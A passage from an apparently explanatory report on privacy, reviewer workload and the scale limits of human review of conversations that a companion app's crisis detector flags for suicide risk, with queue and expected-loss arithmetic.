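The privacy objection is harder to answer, because a reviewer is a stranger who reads something the user may have told nobody else, and many people don't expect that. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, describes people paid by OpenAI to read real chats, and notes that Europe's top court has made the company that collects the data responsible for informing users. The companion app can ask for consent when the user signs up, tell them when a reviewer gets involved, and show the reviewer only the saved copy. Removing the reviewer doesn't solve the problem,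 because a false alarm also reveals something private, and to someone the user knows.

Reviewers fall behind if they get too many cases. If 60 arrive per hour and the team can handle 50, then after six hours 60 people are waiting, and the last waits more than an hour. The app should then narrow the review band around a 4.8% chance of danger, where a review is most useful. With the original costs and a reviewer who is always right, a review there lowers the expected loss by about 0.45, compared with 0.2 at a 30% chance. At 30%, the app can send the alert without waiting for a review.

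At the scale of ChatGPT, the automated system has to filter out nearly all conversations before human review. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT, and a five-minute review for each person would take more than 2,000 full-time reviewers. Reviewers therefore see only what the detector flags, so they can stop false alarms but can't catch cases it missed. To find missed cases, the companion app's developers would have to ask users for permission to review a random sample of the conversations in which the app sent no alert.
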